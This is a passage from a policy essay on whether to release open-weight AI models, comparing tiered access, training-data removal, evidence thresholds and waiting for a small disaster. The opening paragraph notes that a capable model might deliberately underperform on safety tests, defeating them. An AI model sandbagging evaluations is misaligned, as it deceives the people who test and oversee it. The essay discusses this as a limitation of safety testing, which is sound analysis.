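Tests can still miss dangerous abilities. Häggström points out that testers can try only a small fraction of the situations a model will face, that people keep finding new abilities months after release, and that a capable model might deliberately underperform. He concludes that such testing fundamentally does not work as a defence against a deceptive AI. The problem is less severe when the threat is a human attacker, but an open model still needs a wider safety margin than a closed one, because its developer cannot act on what people discover later.

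### Tiers of access and lines inside the model

A threshold can lead to restricted access, a middle option between open release and secrecy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that most models stay open and that access narrows as the danger grows. If a model exceeds the safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it. The paper compares this with UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to medical data. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never gives them the weights.

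The proposal asks government AI safety institutes and outside experts to define the thresholds, which leaves its most important part open. Özcan and colleagues show why shared thresholds would help. In 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek released, with few constraints, an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They admit that those benchmarks do not measure the same thing as Anthropic's safety tests.

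With verified downloads, one approved user can leak the files, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. A sandbox is safer against leaks, but it gives up much of the privacy and independence that people want from open weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

The tiered approach would also have suited the H5N1 papers, since nobody had a system for sharing their methods with only some scientists.

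A developer can also draw the line inside the model by leaving dangerous material out of its training. Moonshot did this with cyberattack material in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model in early December 2026.

Leaving out such material may do little to reduce a model's hacking ability, because much of the skill is ordinary programming. Removing enough to make the model bad at hacking would probably hurt its programming too. Detailed virology may be easier to take out, since few users need it, but a user could give the model the missing papers or connect it to a web browser. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues seemed to benefit mainly from AI's help in finding the right documents, so a model that can still search and read well would still pose some of the risk.

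Özcan and colleagues discuss other methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge or resist harmful retraining. They call these methods promising but at an early stage. The methods matter for the parity argument because they would allow the same rule for models and publications, which is to remove the dangerous part and release the rest.

### Asking for confident evidence first

The AI Frontiers essay proposes permitting powerful open models by default. A government could restrict a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures could not reduce, and only if the evidence for that risk met a minimum level of confidence. The essay would allow restrictions on technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible use. A small model built only to design pathogens would presumably qualify.

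The requirement to try less burdensome measures first is sensible. If screening DNA orders would remove most of the danger from a model, it would be wasteful to withhold the weights as well. The rule about confidence is harder to apply, because the essay does not specify how strong the evidence must be. A randomised trial showing a large effect might be enough, in which case the rule would give nearly the same results as a capability threshold. If the rule requires evidence from a real attack, it would be useless for preventing a pandemic.

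The essay also treats confidence as a third factor in risk, alongside probability and consequence. This can count uncertainty twice. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of a pandemic is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%. The average, 0.1%, already includes the uncertainty. Halving it because the analyst is unsure would give 0.05%, although the true figure is as likely to be above the average as below it. Low confidence is a good reason to look for more evidence, but not to lower the estimate of the risk.

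The same standard should apply to the essay's warning that closed models will lead to "digital feudalism", with every business and public agency dependent on a few companies, because that is also a projection. The essay also claims that the best models of August 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That was reasonable for laboratory work at the time, but GLM-5.3 has since made the claim hard to defend for hacking.

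### Waiting for the first small disaster

Scott Alexander's argument on Astral Codex Ten is mainly about political strategy. He thinks campaigners should make honest predictions and wait for a first small disaster, or "foreshock", to persuade the public. He accepts that they may support other good policies that happen to hurt open models, provided they admit that effect. He also thinks supporters of open weights have a point about freedom and deserve the chance to show that their approach can work.

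The plan depends on a small disaster coming before a large one. Alexander expects a warning when AI has made attacks only twice as effective, long before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, but he concedes that there might be no attacks in between.

Going from 2 times to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. The table shows the chance that no attack happens during those doublings. The Global Terrorism Database records 33 biological attacks in 50 years, or about two every three years. Most were crude, so the last row uses a lower assumed rate of one attempt every ten years that is serious enough to serve as a warning.

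| Attempts | Effectiveness doubles every 4 months | Effectiveness doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Two every three years | 14% chance of no warning | 0.3% |
| One every ten years | 74% | 41% |

If progress is fast and attempts are rare, there would probably be no warning. Alexander replies that AI will also make attacks more frequent, which would help his case considerably if true. Suppose attempts start at one every ten years, their effectiveness doubles every four months, and their frequency rises in proportion to their effectiveness. The first attempt then has an even chance of coming before attacks are about 16 times as effective.

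Even so, a ban at that point would stop only new releases. Attackers would keep every model already on the internet, including the ones that made them 16 times as effective.

Alexander also replies that hacking alone will alarm governments before AI becomes much use to bioterrorists. The evidence so far supports that order, since open models can already build working attacks on browsers, while the laboratory trial found little benefit for novices. But governments might respond to hacking by patching software faster, without restricting open weights. That could be the right response to hacking, but it wouldn't reduce the risk from biological viruses.

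Vredenburgh raises a moral objection to a related strategy of deploying AI and hoping for an accident that prompts a change in policy. An official who neglects safety to provoke such an accident uses the victims as a means to an end. If officials do not intend an accident, they must rely mostly on luck for a suitable one, which has to be bad enough to change policy but not so bad that humanity cannot recover. Alexander is not in the official's position, because he does not want an accident and is only deciding how campaigners should use their limited influence. The objection applies more to a government that could require testing at modest cost and chooses to wait.

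Waiting also does not settle what a government should restrict afterwards. The bombing suspect in Kansas copied a device from *Reader's Digest*, and a rule against anything that contributed to an attack would have banned the magazine. Alexander predicts that governments will panic and ban everything, which is a good reason to prepare a better rule beforehand.

### The verdicts compared

| Rule | Textbook | Search engine | Pathogen paper | Dangerous open model |
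|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong precaution | Forbids publishing and suppressing | Forbids running and closing | Forbids publishing and suppressing | Forbids releasing and withholding |
| Gardiner's conditions | Publish | Allow | Withhold the methods if little is lost | Withhold if closed access keeps most benefits |
| Taleb's ruin rule | Ban if a pandemic is ruin | Ban if a pandemic is ruin | Ban if a pandemic is ruin | Ban if a pandemic is ruin |
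| Extended industrial limit | Borderline | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Cost-benefit | Publish | Allow | Depends on the estimates | Depends on the estimates |
| Threshold for help to novices | Publish | Allow | Publish | Withhold |
| Confident evidence first | Publish | Allow | Publish | Withhold if the evidence suffices and cheaper measures fail |
| Waiting for a disaster | Publish | Allow | Publish | Release |

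Gardiner's conditions, cost-benefit analysis and the capability threshold can all distinguish the textbook and the search engine from the dangerous model without treating AI as a special case. The demand for confident evidence can too, if a trial counts as evidence.

Gardiner's rule assumes that people would lose little without the weights. This is more likely to be true if closed access is cheap and private, and if no single company can take it away. Anyone who relies on the rule therefore has a reason to support better access to closed models.

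Cost-benefit analysis depends on estimates of harm and benefit that are good enough to show which is larger. It is the only one of these rules that could approve a model known to help novices make a virus, if the model also saved enough lives. Some people will see that as an advantage, and others will think nobody should make such a trade on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

The capability threshold can be set without estimating how many terrorists there are, but whoever sets it has to assume there are enough for the capability to matter. The threshold also doesn't account for benefits, so it is defensible only if it is high enough that few models above it would have benefits that justify releasing them. Greatly improving novices' chances of making a pandemic virus is probably a high enough threshold, but answering their biology questions somewhat better than a search engine is too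 low.

All of these rules also assume that withholding a model keeps its abilities from attackers. If a foreign developer has already published an equally capable model, the threshold would still rule out release, but withholding the model would protect hardly anyone. The strongest open models come from China, so even a well-reasoned rule could fail if only American companies follow it.
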